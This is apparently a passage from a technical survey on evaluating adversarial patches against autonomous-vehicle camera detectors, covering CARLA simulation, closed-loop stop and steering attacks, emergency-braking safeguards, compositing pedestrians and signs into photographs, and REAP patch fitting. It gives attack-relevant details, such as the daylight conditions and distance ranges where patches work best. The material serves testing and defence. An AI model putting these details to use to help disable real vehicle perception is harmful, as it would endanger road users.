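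Nesti and colleagues also tested two methods that try to remove the patch. Z-Mask covers suspicious regions, and local gradient smoothing blurs areas with a lot of fine, high-contrast detail. Against one segmentation network, the patches had little measurable effect in six of the ten scenes, and in those scenes the defences hurt performance more than they helped.

The patch hardly changed mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for object detection, although the researchers could see its effect in the images. The score probably diluted the effect because it averages over all labelled objects, and CARLA also labels tiny or partly hidden objects that a detector may miss anyway. A tester interested in the pedestrian next to the billboard would learn more by counting how often the detector misses that pedestrian.

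### A green surface that takes any patch

Liu and colleagues built their tool in the same year for GARD, a programme on deceptive inputs funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their plain green placeholder can take a new pattern while the simulation is running. An earlier GARD dataset, DAPRICOT, used a similar green surface only to measure colour. Its software compared the green in the finished image with the original green to work out how the light had changed it, then applied the same change to the patch and pasted it on. The colours matched better, but the patch still looked pasted on, and the method could not wrap it around a 3D object. When a pattern is streamed into the running simulation, CARLA handles both the lighting and the wrapping itself.

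Researchers can share such a dataset as a configuration file and a seed instead of an archive of images. In one example, two pedestrians walk past each other in sun, rain or fog while three sensors record 300 frames.

Liu and colleagues used the tool to test a defence that removes the background of a video, including the patch. It worked while the camera was still. When they made the camera shake slightly, with a small change to the configuration file, the defence no longer removed the patch. It had relied on a fixed camera, but a camera on a moving car moves with the car.

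The programme's test software, Armory, came with reference results for CARLA street scenes. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives two values for each measure. Under one standard patch attack, mean average precision fell from 0.76 to 0.68 in one set of values and from 0.72 to 0.66 in the other. The share of objects the detector missed rose from 19% to 27% and from 22% to 28%, respectively. The detector therefore missed about a fifth of the objects even without a patch, and the attack gain (the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it) was only 8 and 6 percentage points.

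### What came after the first datasets

Both tools are now mainly of historical interest. The two object detectors in CARLA-GeAR were already several years old in 2022, and a patch optimised against an old detector is a weak test of a new one. The tools' methods have stayed in use longer. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) added random objects to one of the CARLA-GeAR billboard scenes and rendered it from several viewpoints to test a defence that uses more than one view. Researchers were still streaming patches into CARLA in 2025.

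Later tools made it easier to swap the parts of a test. CARLA-A3, presented by Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024) in *Demo*, has separate modules for the scene, the attack, the placement of the patch, the detector and the evaluation. In demonstration videos, Lan and colleagues ran the same stop-sign scene with patches from four attack methods, then showed clean and patched signs in different weather. They reported no success rates. *MetAdv* (2025) connects CARLA to physical tests in one platform. Other researchers reconstruct real streets instead of using invented towns.

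### What simulated scenes offer and what they lack

Exact labels save a great deal of work, but they don't settle which objects are visible. CARLA can list every 3D box in the town, but Nesti and colleagues had to use rules of thumb to decide which ones the camera could see. The same seed gives the same picture, but a complete driving system can behave differently in two runs with identical settings, so each condition needs more than one run. The clearest advantage of simulation is safety, since a simulated car can hit the vehicle in front several hundred times in a day without hurting anyone.

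Surfaces and light in CARLA still look visibly different from those in photographs. Three of the networks that Nesti and colleagues tested had been trained on images of real streets, so they had to be recalibrated on 100 CARLA images first, and the tests covered these adjusted versions. The simulated camera has settings for blur, shutter speed and aperture, but someone has to match them to a particular camera and model the noise of a real sensor separately.

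The CARLA-GeAR scenes also have limited variety. They are all in one town, and 50 images taken around one billboard all show the same corner.

The results of a simulation also depend on the detector being tested. *CATI*, an open-source framework for testing attacks on vehicle cameras, includes versions of the common detector YOLO that its developers trained for driving. Several attacks that fooled the freely available versions of YOLO failed against these. Even a visually realistic simulation may therefore overstate the danger to a car if it uses a general-purpose detector.

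Nesti and colleagues found that weather made little difference to how well their patches worked, but they tested only clear or cloudy skies and light rain. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on such images. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports a larger effect. In CARLA, a patch lowered a detector's confidence in a stop sign by 70% in good light but by only 38% in rain.

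Sharma, Narayan and colleagues (2024), in *AVATAR*, found the same tendency. They attached a patch to a board on a simulated vehicle and recorded a detector's confidence in identifying the vehicle over 100 drives, 40 without the patch and 60 with it. Without the patch, confidence stayed above 85% in all weather. With it, confidence fell and fluctuated, most of all at clear noon and less in rain, dust storms and darkness. An attacker using this kind of patch would therefore do best in clear daylight, not at night as in the taxi example.

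### When the driving system acts on the error

AVATAR runs in real time and in traffic, but according to its *Experimental Workflow for AVATAR*, CARLA's autopilot drives the car. The detector runs alongside and doesn't affect steering or braking. If its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the drop is recorded, but the car drives the same way. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the car acts on what it perceives, and its actions change what it sees next.

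In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on three complete, unmodified driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Two, TCP and NEAT, predict points along the path ahead, which a controller turns into steering and speed commands. The third, Rails, predicts the commands directly.

Patches on the road stopped all three. Wong and colleagues tested TCP under four conditions: no patch, random noise, a patch made without accounting for CARLA's lighting, and one that accounted for it. Only the last stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result.

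Steering the car off course was much harder. On a straight road and in a right turn, the patches changed the network's predicted direction, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP and NEAT compare the predicted direction with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS if the two are too far apart. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept to the turn even without the rule, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculated from the routes that the GPS rule alone makes such an attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. The tested programs apparently had no comparable check against unnecessary stops.

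The patches in these tests had an unrealistic advantage, though. CARLA's daylight bleached their colours, so Wong and colleagues set the patch surface to "Unlit", which replaces the light in brackets in the surface colour formula with a constant. The patch then looks the same in sun and in shade, more like a screen than a print. The successful stops might depend on this setting, but the finding about the GPS rule does not, since the rule also held when the researchers bypassed the network and fed in a constant left turn.

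### How many missed frames make a missed stop

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite error, in which a car drives past a patched stop sign. The simulated car approaches at a constant speed between 20 and 40 km/h and normally processes 20 frames a second. To prevent false stops, it starts to brake only after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. The car stopped before the line at every speed when the sign had no patch, but with the patch its performance worsened rapidly as speed rose.

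A simplified calculation shows how speed can matter even if the patch is equally strong in every frame. Suppose the sign is visible to the detector over the last 20 metres and the patch hides it in 90% of frames. The car then gets $n = 72$ frames at 20 km/h but only 36 at 40 km/h. If the frames were independent, and any three detections were enough, the chance of a missed stop would be

$$P(\text{missed}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\; 0.9^{\,n-k},$$

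which is about 2% at 20 km/h and 29% at 40 km/h. The attack success rate per frame is 90% in both cases.

By the same formula, halving the frame rate would do as much harm as doubling the speed. Wu and colleagues tried lower frame rates and found that the outcome for the undefended car depended mainly on its speed. When detection fails in one frame, it therefore probably fails in neighbouring frames too, as expected if the patch's effect depends on distance. A faster car also has less room to brake once it detects the sign.

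The distance at which the patch works therefore matters. In an outdoor test, a printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, but it made the detector miss the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. A car at 40 km/h would get about 14 frames in the first stretch, more than enough to satisfy the three-frame rule before the patch took effect.

The brightness of the patch changed the result too. Wu and colleagues adjusted its lightness $L$ with a setting $\zeta$ between 0 and 1:

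$$L' = (1-\zeta)\,L_{\text{patch}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{matched}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{matched}}$ is the patch's lightness after rescaling so that its average and spread equal those of the surroundings. At $\zeta = 0$ the patch keeps its original lightness, and at $\zeta = 1$ its lightness is fully matched. Its colour stays the same. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops at $\zeta = 0.6$ and more than 10% at $\zeta = 1$. The main tests used $\zeta = 0.5$. A result reported at only one value of $\zeta$ depends partly on the tester's choice, and it isn't obvious which value comes closest to a printed sign in daylight.

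AdROD itself is a defence that generates up to ten varied copies of the detector, assuming that a single patch will not fool them all in the same way. One version runs the copies on every frame, and it missed no stops at any tested speed. The other saves computing time by normally running only the ordinary detector and a tracker, which predicts where a detected object should be in the next frame. It runs the copies only if a tracked sign suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames. This version missed no stops up to 35 km/h and rarely missed one at 40 km/h.

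The car travels farther during the three-frame wait when the computer is slower. At 40 km/h, it covers 1.7 metres at 20 frames a second and 6.7 metres at 5 frames a second. In tests at 5 to 10 frames a second, the tracking version missed more stops. It also has to detect the sign before it can track it, so a patch that hid the sign from the beginning would never trigger the defence. The version that runs all the time manages only 5.4 frames a second on a small vehicle computer, compared with 68.7 for the tracking version when nothing is wrong. Even at a frame rate that low, the always-on version missed no stops at 40 km/h in the simulation.

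### Emergency braking and the driver

Most cars have other safeguards against a missed vehicle, including emergency braking and, for now, usually a driver. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested these safeguards with OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. OpenPilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times.

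Chen and colleagues altered the output of OpenPilot's perception directly instead of rendering patches, by amounts measured in earlier patch studies. To imitate a patch on the vehicle in front, they added 10 metres to the perceived distance when the true distance was below 80 metres, 15 metres when it was below 25, and 38 metres when it was below 20. To imitate a patch on the road, they changed the predicted curvature of the path by 3%. Their results therefore show the effects of such errors, but not how often a patch would cause them.

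The car drove at 50 mph (80 km/h) towards slower traffic in six scenarios, with 120 runs for each type of error. With no driver and no safety functions, every run with an attack ended in an accident. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, 10 of them in the scenario where the vehicle in front brakes to a stop. The table gives the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

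| Safeguard | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the falsified distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The large difference in the first column arises because the braking system relies on the time to collision, which it calculates by dividing the distance to the vehicle in front by the closing speed. Suppose the car is still doing 50 mph when it is 20 metres behind a vehicle doing 30 mph. The gap will close in 2.2 seconds, and at this speed the system brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. With 38 metres added to the distance, the calculated time is 6.5 seconds. Braking starts only below 5.9 seconds, so the car does not brake. A separate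 sensor such as a radar would still measure 20 metres.

Emergency braking is not designed to keep a car in its lane, and it prevented only about 40% of the accidents caused by wrong curvature, mostly by stopping the car before it left the lane. When both errors occurred together, adding emergency braking to the driver's reactions lowered the share of prevented accidents from 69% to 52%, because the braking system had priority and overrode the driver.

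The simulated drivers had little time to correct steering errors. They prevented 78% of the accidents from wrong curvature when their reaction time was one second, but only 40% when it was 3.5 seconds. They followed fixed rules, while real drivers may be distracted or may brake and steer at the same time. A level 4 taxi has no supervising driver, so only the two rows for emergency braking alone apply to it, and the independence of the braking system's sensor matters much more.

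### An error that lasts

Unnecessary stops also depend on how long the error persists. In tests by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, two pedestrians sharing a patch stopped the car only if they walked along with the car. The patch was a camellia with an adversarial pattern worked into it. The researchers tried seven shirt designs on the pair, including plain shirts, a picture of a red camellia without the pattern, and single halves of the flower or the patch. Across all seven designs, walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and standing pairs in none of 70.

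While the shirts stayed in view, the driving program repeatedly reported a stop sign and slowed the vehicle before the junction, which made the vehicle easier to bring to a complete stop. This works only where traffic moves at roughly walking pace.

The evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered is much weaker, as the results for three of the walking pairs show:

| Shirts | Stop signs reported per run | Pedestrians reported per run | Runs in which the car stopped |
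|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.0 | 4.6 | 1 of 10 |
| Camellia | 23.0 | 0.9 | 3 of 10 |
| Camellia with adversarial pattern | 22.3 | 1.6 | 5 of 10 |

The difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.65$), and even the difference between five and one is not significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.14$). On the detector that the researchers had used to make the patch, the pattern succeeded 33% of the time and the plain flower under 1%, but that advantage largely disappeared when a different program drove the car.

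The location may also have contributed. The junction normally has a stop sign, which the researchers had removed, and the program reported about six stop signs per run there even with no pedestrians in sight. The program was also the only one of 27 available driving programs that reliably stopped for real stop signs, so the others could not have been used in this test.

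## Placing road users and signs into photographed backgrounds

A photograph of a real street has the surfaces and light that CARLA lacks, but it rarely shows exactly the road user or sign needed for a test. Testers can insert the missing object, which is called compositing. For the taxi, they might take a photograph of an empty crossing on a wet evening and add a pedestrian whose jacket will carry the patch. If the pedestrian is the wrong size or has a visible seam, the detector may miss them for that reason alone.

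### Choosing a spot and removing lens distortion

The tester first picks a photograph that falls in the right cell of the operational design domain and suits the object. *ContextShift* (2026) placed 1,079 objects on 30 backgrounds each and tried five levels of blending, from raw pasting to aggressive colour matching. Incompatible backgrounds made objects harder to detect at every blending level, so better blending won't make up for placing a pedestrian in an implausible setting.

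Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining steps unusually fully in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted pedestrians and cars into recorded drives to test whether driving models would brake for them. They used a spot only if it was empty, meaning that the car's laser scanner had recorded fewer than five points in the space the object would fill, ignoring points within 15 centimetres of the ground.

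Lenses bend straight lines, most of all near the edge of the picture. In a common model, a point that an ideal camera would show at distance $r$ from the image centre, measured in focal lengths, appears at

$$r' = r\,(1 + k_1 r^2 + k_2 r^4).$$

Testers find the lens distortion coefficients $k_1$ and $k_2$ by photographing a known pattern. With $k_1 = -0.3$ and $k_2 = 0$, a point at a distance of $r = 0.5$ focal lengths from the image's optical centre moves to 0.4625. If the focal length is 1,200 pixels, the point shifts by 45 pixels, about twice the width in the image of a pedestrian 30 metres away.

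One solution is to remove the photograph's lens distortion, insert the object and then reapply the distortion. This resamples the whole picture twice, which slightly blurs the street. Theodoridis and colleagues instead render the object for a distortion-free camera, distort only the rendering, and insert it into the unaltered photograph.

### Ground, position and scale

Theodoridis and colleagues find the ground by fitting a plane to the laser points within four metres of the object. They use the plane only if at least 80 points lie within 12 centimetres of it. Pedestrians lean at most 2° from vertical, even on a slope.

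The distance to the spot determines the object's size in the image. For an ideal pinhole camera,

$$h = \frac{fH}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $H$ the real height or width, and $d$ the distance. With $f = 1{,}200$, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is $1{,}200 \times 1.7 / 30 = 68$ pixels tall at 30 metres and 204 pixels tall at 10 metres. The table adds the taxi's approximate stopping distances from 50 and 30 km/h, which are 21 and 9 metres.

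| Distance | Height of pedestrian | Width of a 0.5 m patch | Width of jacket covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 68 pixels | 20 pixels | 2.5 cm |
| 21 m | 97 pixels | 29 pixels | 1.8 cm |
| 10 m | 204 pixels | 60 pixels | 0.8 cm |
| 9 m | 227 pixels | 67 pixels | 0.8 cm |

Each camera pixel averages the colours of the area it covers, so stripes much thinner than 2.5 centimetres merge at 30 metres. Wang and colleagues used patches of 128 by 128 pixels. If such a patch were half a metre wide, each camera pixel would average about 41 patch pixels at 30 metres.

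Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. If a detector shrinks an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the patch is less than 7 pixels wide at 30 metres and 20 pixels wide at 10 metres. At the distance where the taxi has to start braking from 50 km/h, only the patch's coarse shapes and colours can affect the detector.

Photographs without laser scans need another cue for scale. On a flat road, a level camera at height $C$ records a pedestrian's feet $fC/d$ pixels below the horizon. Dividing the pedestrian's height in the image by this distance cancels both $f$ and $d$:

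$$\frac{h}{y_{\text{feet}} - y_{\text{horizon}}} = \frac{H}{C}.$$

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a 1.7-metre pedestrian's height in the image is always 1.13 times the distance from their feet to the horizon. *MixedPeds* (2017) describes a method that estimates a similar ratio, along with the street's vanishing point, from the highest-confidence outputs of an existing pedestrian detector.

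This shortcut is sensitive to camera tilt. If the car's nose dips by one degree during braking, the scene moves about 21 pixels up the image. A tester who still used the old horizon would mistake a spot 30 metres away for one at 46 metres and draw the pedestrian 44 pixels tall instead of 68.

### Occlusion, light and shadow

To let a parked car hide the pedestrian's legs, Theodoridis and colleagues estimate the depth of the scene at every pixel with a neural network and scale the result to match the laser points. They hide a pixel of the inserted object at distance $d$ if the scene is closer to the camera by more than

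$$\max(0.55\text{ m},\; 0.045\,d).$$

The margin keeps errors in the depth estimate from cutting holes in the object. At 30 metres the margin is 1.35 metres, so a bicycle one metre in front of the pedestrian would not hide any part of them. The researchers checked 100 composites by hand and found no occlusion errors, which puts the true error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. A patch test needs this check too, since one mistake can remove a corner of the patch or draw the patch over a lamp post that stands in front of it.

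Theodoridis and colleagues take the light's colour from the sky in the photograph and its strength from the median brightness. This method suits an overcast day better than a street at night, where a lamp may light only one side of a jacket. In dark scenes, Wang and colleagues find small bright spots and place them in 3D as light sources. The light from each source falls off with distance $a$ as $1/(1 + (a/r)^2)$, where $r$ sets its reach. With $r = 5$ metres, a surface 5 metres from the lamp receives half the maximum, and one 10 metres away receives a fifth.

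The lighting of the inserted pedestrian also affected the patch's success rate, which fell from 85% to 71% when Wang and colleagues made the patch under uniform light.

After rendering, Theodoridis and colleagues use a second network to match the object's colours to its surroundings. In a patch test, such a network could also recolour the adversarial pattern. It is safer to adjust the pedestrian's colours before adding the patch, and to match the patch's brightness separately.

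An object without a shadow seems to float. Chen, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *GeoSim*, a system for inserting vehicles into street videos, compute the shadow from two renderings of the ground, one with the vehicle and one without:

$$I_{\text{new}} = I_{\text{street}} \times \frac{R_{\text{with}}}{R_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the vehicle dims the rendered ground to 60% of its brightness, a road pixel with a brightness of 120 drops to 72, and the road's texture remains visible. Both GeoSim and ReactBench-AD create only the soft shadow of a cloudy day. On a sunny street, the inserted object would lack the hard shadows of the objects around it, so cloudy backgrounds suit both methods better.

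People preferred GeoSim's images with shadows to those without in 72% of comparisons. However, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an automatic score of how much a set of images differs from real ones, was slightly worse with shadows, at 14.3 compared with 13.7 without. Neither test measured how shadows affect a detector.

### Camera noise and the label

A rendered object is sharper and less noisy than the photograph around it. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore blur it with a standard deviation of 0.55 pixels and add noise at the level they measure in the nearby parts of the photograph. Their software then checks that nothing outside the object and its shadow has changed. In a patch test, the blur and noise have to cover the patch too, or it will be the sharpest thing in the picture.

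The last step is to recompute the label, because bending and occlusion have changed the object's outline. If a parked car hides the lower half of the pedestrian but the label still encloses the whole body, a detector that outlines the visible half perfectly would get an IoU of 0.5, and the slightest error would turn the detection into a miss. Some datasets label hidden parts, however, and the test should follow the convention in the detector's training data. The box should exclude the shadow. When Theodoridis and colleagues test a detector, they exclude the shadow by drawing the box around pixels that changed by more than 40 grey levels.

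### CompGTSRB: from pasted signs to printed patches

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used compositing to prepare a detector and patches for the front camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle. They then printed the patches and tested them.

D'Urso and colleagues' dataset, CompGTSRB, combines backgrounds from this camera with signs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection in which many signs are centred and closely cropped. They calibrated the camera, corrected the lens distortion in each background, pasted in a sign at a random position and size, and restored the distortion. They then moved the label's bounding box to match.

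The researchers matched each sign's brightness to a background by choosing the one with the closest average pixel value. Some types of sign were rare in GTSRB, so they reused those signs and multiplied their pixel values by the ratio of the background's average to the sign's. If the background averages 120 and the sign 60, for example, the sign's pixel values double, and any above 127 are capped at 255, which removes detail in those areas. They also discarded composites that came out too dark.

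D'Urso and colleagues trained two versions of the detector YOLOv5 on the composites, a larger one for making patches and a smaller one to run on the vehicle. They made the patches with an image generator, starting from a peacock, a dog and a bear, to make them look less like noise. They printed the patches in three sizes and mounted them at three positions on a stop sign, 0.30 to 0.90 metres from the camera. They also tested plain white and black squares as neutral patches. The vehicle and sign stood still while the detector ran for 15 seconds per setting.

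The table shows the mean stop-sign confidence without a patch and the change caused by the large patches, averaged over the three positions.

| Distance | No patch | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
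| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, the large optimised patches reduced confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, but a white square of the same size reduced it by 0.27. Most of the effect therefore came from covering the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square reduced confidence more than any of the optimised patches. The optimised pattern made the clearest difference on the small patches at 0.30 metres, where plain squares changed confidence by about 0.02 at most and the optimised patches lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22.

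Even with the strongest patch, average confidence was 0.42, which still counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.4. Confidence may have fallen below the threshold in some frames or positions, but the study reports averages, not the number of missed signs. Without a patch, confidence varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with no steady trend over distance, and this variation is larger than many of the effects in the table.

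The distances were also very short. At 0.30 metres, the large patch filled 14.2% of the picture. A half-metre patch would fill the same share of a 1,920 by 1,080 image at about 1.1 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. On the same basis, the 0.90-metre setting corresponds to about 3.3 metres. The optimised patches had almost no effect even at that distance, which is well short of the 9 metres the taxi needs to stop from 30 km/h. Other patches can work farther away. In an outdoor test by Wu and colleagues, a printed patch hid a stop sign between 8 and 4 metres.

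D'Urso and colleagues found that a patch used in composite images still had an effect when printed, at least at close range. They did not train a comparison detector on GTSRB alone, so their results do not show how much the matched backgrounds helped.

### Inserting 3D models and rendered vehicles

A flat sign can be copied from another photograph, but a vehicle or pedestrian often has to be shown from an angle that nobody photographed. GeoSim uses about 8,000 vehicles reconstructed from camera images and laser scans. It uses a detailed map to place them in lanes, rejects placements that would cause collisions, and favours vehicles recorded from an angle and distance similar to those in the new scene. People preferred the results to cut-and-paste images in 98.5% of comparisons.

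Chen, Rong and colleagues also added the composites to the training data of two segmentation networks. On real photographs, the IoU for cars rose from 87.8% to 91.2% for one network and from 88.7% to 89.2% for the other. The inserted cars were realistic enough for the networks to learn from, but these results do not establish that a detector treats them like real ones. The composites still had errors, including wrong occlusion, distorted shapes, and vehicles whose lighting did not match the street.

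Neural rendering goes further by generating the whole image. A network trained on recordings of a street produces images of it from new viewpoints, and vehicles can be moved as separate objects. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) uses this to put a recorded vehicle on a collision course with the camera car. One driving model detected 97% of stationary vehicles at 5 to 15 metres and 89% at 25 to 35 metres, while another detected 100% and 70%. The matching rule was lenient, as a detection counted if it overlapped the vehicle at all or if its centre was within two metres of the vehicle's. The tests had no inserted pedestrians because the renderer could not handle bodies that change shape.

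In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) found a much larger problem with the same renderer, NeuRAD. They compared real nuScenes images with renderings from the same viewpoints, without inserting any objects. Mean average precision fell by 24%, 48% and 58% for three detectors on the renderings. The detectors' outputs on real and rendered images also agreed less for distant objects.

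By contrast, one model's overall detection score in *NeuroNCAP* hardly changed, from 0.490 on real images to 0.489 on renderings, while the other's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. That comparison covered only 14 hand-picked sequences, used a larger version of the renderer, and left out pedestrians and distant objects. The size of the drop also differed between the models, so a tester can't assume a renderer that works for one detector will work for another.

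Lindström and colleagues reduced the gap by training the detectors further on rendered images. For the two worst detectors, the loss fell from 58% to 27% and from 48% to 24%. But a patch tester who retrains a detector this way is no longer testing the one that runs in the car.

Detectors do better on the newest composites made with ordinary 3D models. Theodoridis and colleagues used 42 human models and seven cars, and a standard detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects in more than 51,000 front-camera images. A detection counted only if its confidence and IoU were both at least 0.5 and the original photograph had no such detection in the same place. The detector did worst on distant standing pedestrians in one of the two datasets, where it found 95.7%, so a patch test on those pedestrians would start with a miss rate of about 4% before anyone added a patch.

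The driving models mostly failed to avoid the inserted objects. To test whether the compositing caused this, Theodoridis and colleagues gave three of the models 308 real photographs with a stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the data on the car's own motion. None of the three models planned a safe path when a collision was a second or less away. Compositing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures to avoid inserted cars, but the test did not include real pedestrians.

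### Repainting the object with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, the image generators behind many art and editing tools, can add the light and shadows that a simple insertion lacks. In *R3D2*, Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025) replaced real road users in photographs with reconstructed 3D copies, then trained a diffusion model to turn the edited images back into the originals. On image crops around the inserted objects, FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 30.0 to 10.6.

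Ljungbergh and colleagues measured only image quality, not detection. Their model sometimes changes an object's shape or position, and can cause flicker because it processes each video frame separately. They also tried general-purpose editors, including GPT-4o, which produced excellent lighting but altered the scene. *DiffusionHarmonizer* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer image and video editors, which often invent content or change areas that should stay intact.

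This weakness is serious for a patch test because a diffusion model that repaints a jacket with a patch already on it may slightly change the pattern being tested. The tester should add the patch after the repainting, even though they must then match its lighting in a separate step.

*MObI* (2025) replaces road users in both camera and laser data, using an earlier or later picture of the same object as a guide. In the paper's tests, a standard detector located the new objects accurately, and its boxes for everything else hardly moved. But that detector used both sensors, so the result is weaker evidence for a system that relies on cameras alone.

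*Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) compares detectors trained with and without inserted signs. Adding diffusion-generated signs to the real data raised average precision by a factor of 1.2 to 7.4. For small signs, however, ordinary pasting worked better than diffusion at two of the four amounts of training data. The test set had only 84 signs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

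### When the detector reacts to the editing

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, showed how much a pasted edge can matter. They trained detectors on household objects pasted into pictures of rooms, then tested them on real photographs:

| Blending in the training images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which adapts the object's colours to the background | 58.4 |
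| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with each method | 73.7 |

When objects were pasted without blending, the detector partly learned to detect the seam instead of the object. It learned to ignore seams by training on the same scene with different ones. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which raw pasting performed worst and a combination of four methods performed best. A detector trained on composites, like the one in the CompGTSRB study, might therefore behave differently on pasted signs than on real ones.

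Edges can also trigger detections in a detector that had no such training. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, found 175 of 179 plain white ovals pasted into street scenes when given the prompt "object on the street". The researchers suspected that the edges alone caused the detections, although a white oval on a road is arguably an object. If a seam helps the detector find a pasted pedestrian in the same way, a patch will appear less effective than it is.

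A seam, an odd colour or the wrong light can just as easily make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose the detector gives a real pedestrian a confidence of 0.85 and a poorly inserted one 0.55, and the patch lowers either value by 0.2. At a threshold of 0.4, the real pedestrian is still detected at 0.65, but the inserted one is missed at 0.35. A tester who only counts misses won't find the problem by testing the inserted pedestrian without a patch, because 0.55 is still above the threshold.

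Scale errors affect both the pedestrian and the patch. If the tester places a pedestrian 30 metres away but draws them 204 pixels tall, the patch is 60 pixels wide instead of 20 and shows detail that would normally be visible only at 10 metres. The detector may also be less likely to recognise a pedestrian whose size is wrong for that part of the road. In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022), a network performed best when its training images contained obstacles of the right size for their position. That network also received a map of the perspective, so other detectors may depend less on whether an object's size fits its position.

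There is less evidence about shadows. The objects in ReactBench-AD had no shadows from direct sunlight, and the detector still found nearly all of them. A missing shadow probably matters little for a clearly visible pedestrian, but it could change the result for one that the detector scores close to its confidence threshold.

Inserting an object can change how a detector handles other objects in the image. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, moved objects from one image into another and found that detectors then mislabelled or stopped detecting other objects, sometimes after only a small change in the inserted object's position. If a detector misses a van after the tester adds a pedestrian with a patch, the cause may be the pedestrian rather than the patch. To isolate the patch's effect, testers therefore need to compare the result with the same composite without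 the patch, not with the original photograph.

Testers can check the insertion method by replacing a real pedestrian with an inserted one of the same size, in the same place and pose, and comparing the detector's confidence in the two. They need to repeat this for many pedestrians at each distance, because a method that works at 10 metres may fail at 30. If the inserted pedestrians consistently score lower, testers need to improve the compositing before adding a patch.

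## Applying the patch so that it looks attached to the object

Software that inserts a patch into a photograph of a street sign has to tilt the patch with the sign and darken it when the sign is in shade, as would happen to a printed patch. The fullest account of how to do this on real photographs is REAP, a benchmark of patched traffic signs that Hingun and colleagues released in 2022 and revised in 2023.

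### How REAP fits a patch to a sign

REAP has 14,651 signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas. It stores the parameters for drawing any patch onto each sign, so a tester can swap in a new patch and run the whole benchmark in about five hours on one graphics card.

Mapillary gives all signs the same label, so the researchers trained a classifier to sort them. One version of the benchmark covers the 100 most common types of sign. The other, REAP-S, has 11 classes based on shape and size, such as octagons and small diamonds, and was the only version in the 2022 release. Knowing the class lets testers specify patch sizes in inches instead of pixels. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches (25 cm) and covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign. But some stop signs measure 24 inches, and testers can't tell the size from a photograph. On a 24-inch sign, the "10-inch" patch is actually 6.7 inches wide.

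To find the sign's position and tilt, the software traces its outline and draws the tightest convex shape around it, which fills in notches left by branches or labelling errors. It fits an ellipse to this shape, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly, and flags the sign for human review if the fitted shape doesn't match the classifier's output. The key points are four corners of the polygon or the four ends of the ellipse's axes. Hingun and colleagues checked every sign by eye and corrected the errors.

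The key points determine the homography $H$, the 3 by 3 matrix that maps a flat surface to its appearance from a given camera position. A point $(x, y)$ on the flat sign appears in the photograph at $(x', y')$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x' = \frac{u}{w}, \quad y' = \frac{v}{w}.$$

Multiplying $H$ by a nonzero constant doesn't change the mapping, so $H$ has eight unknowns. Each key point supplies two equations, so the software needs four key points. Triangular signs have only three corners, so REAP uses an affine transformation for them. This transformation can stretch and slant the patch but keeps parallel lines parallel.

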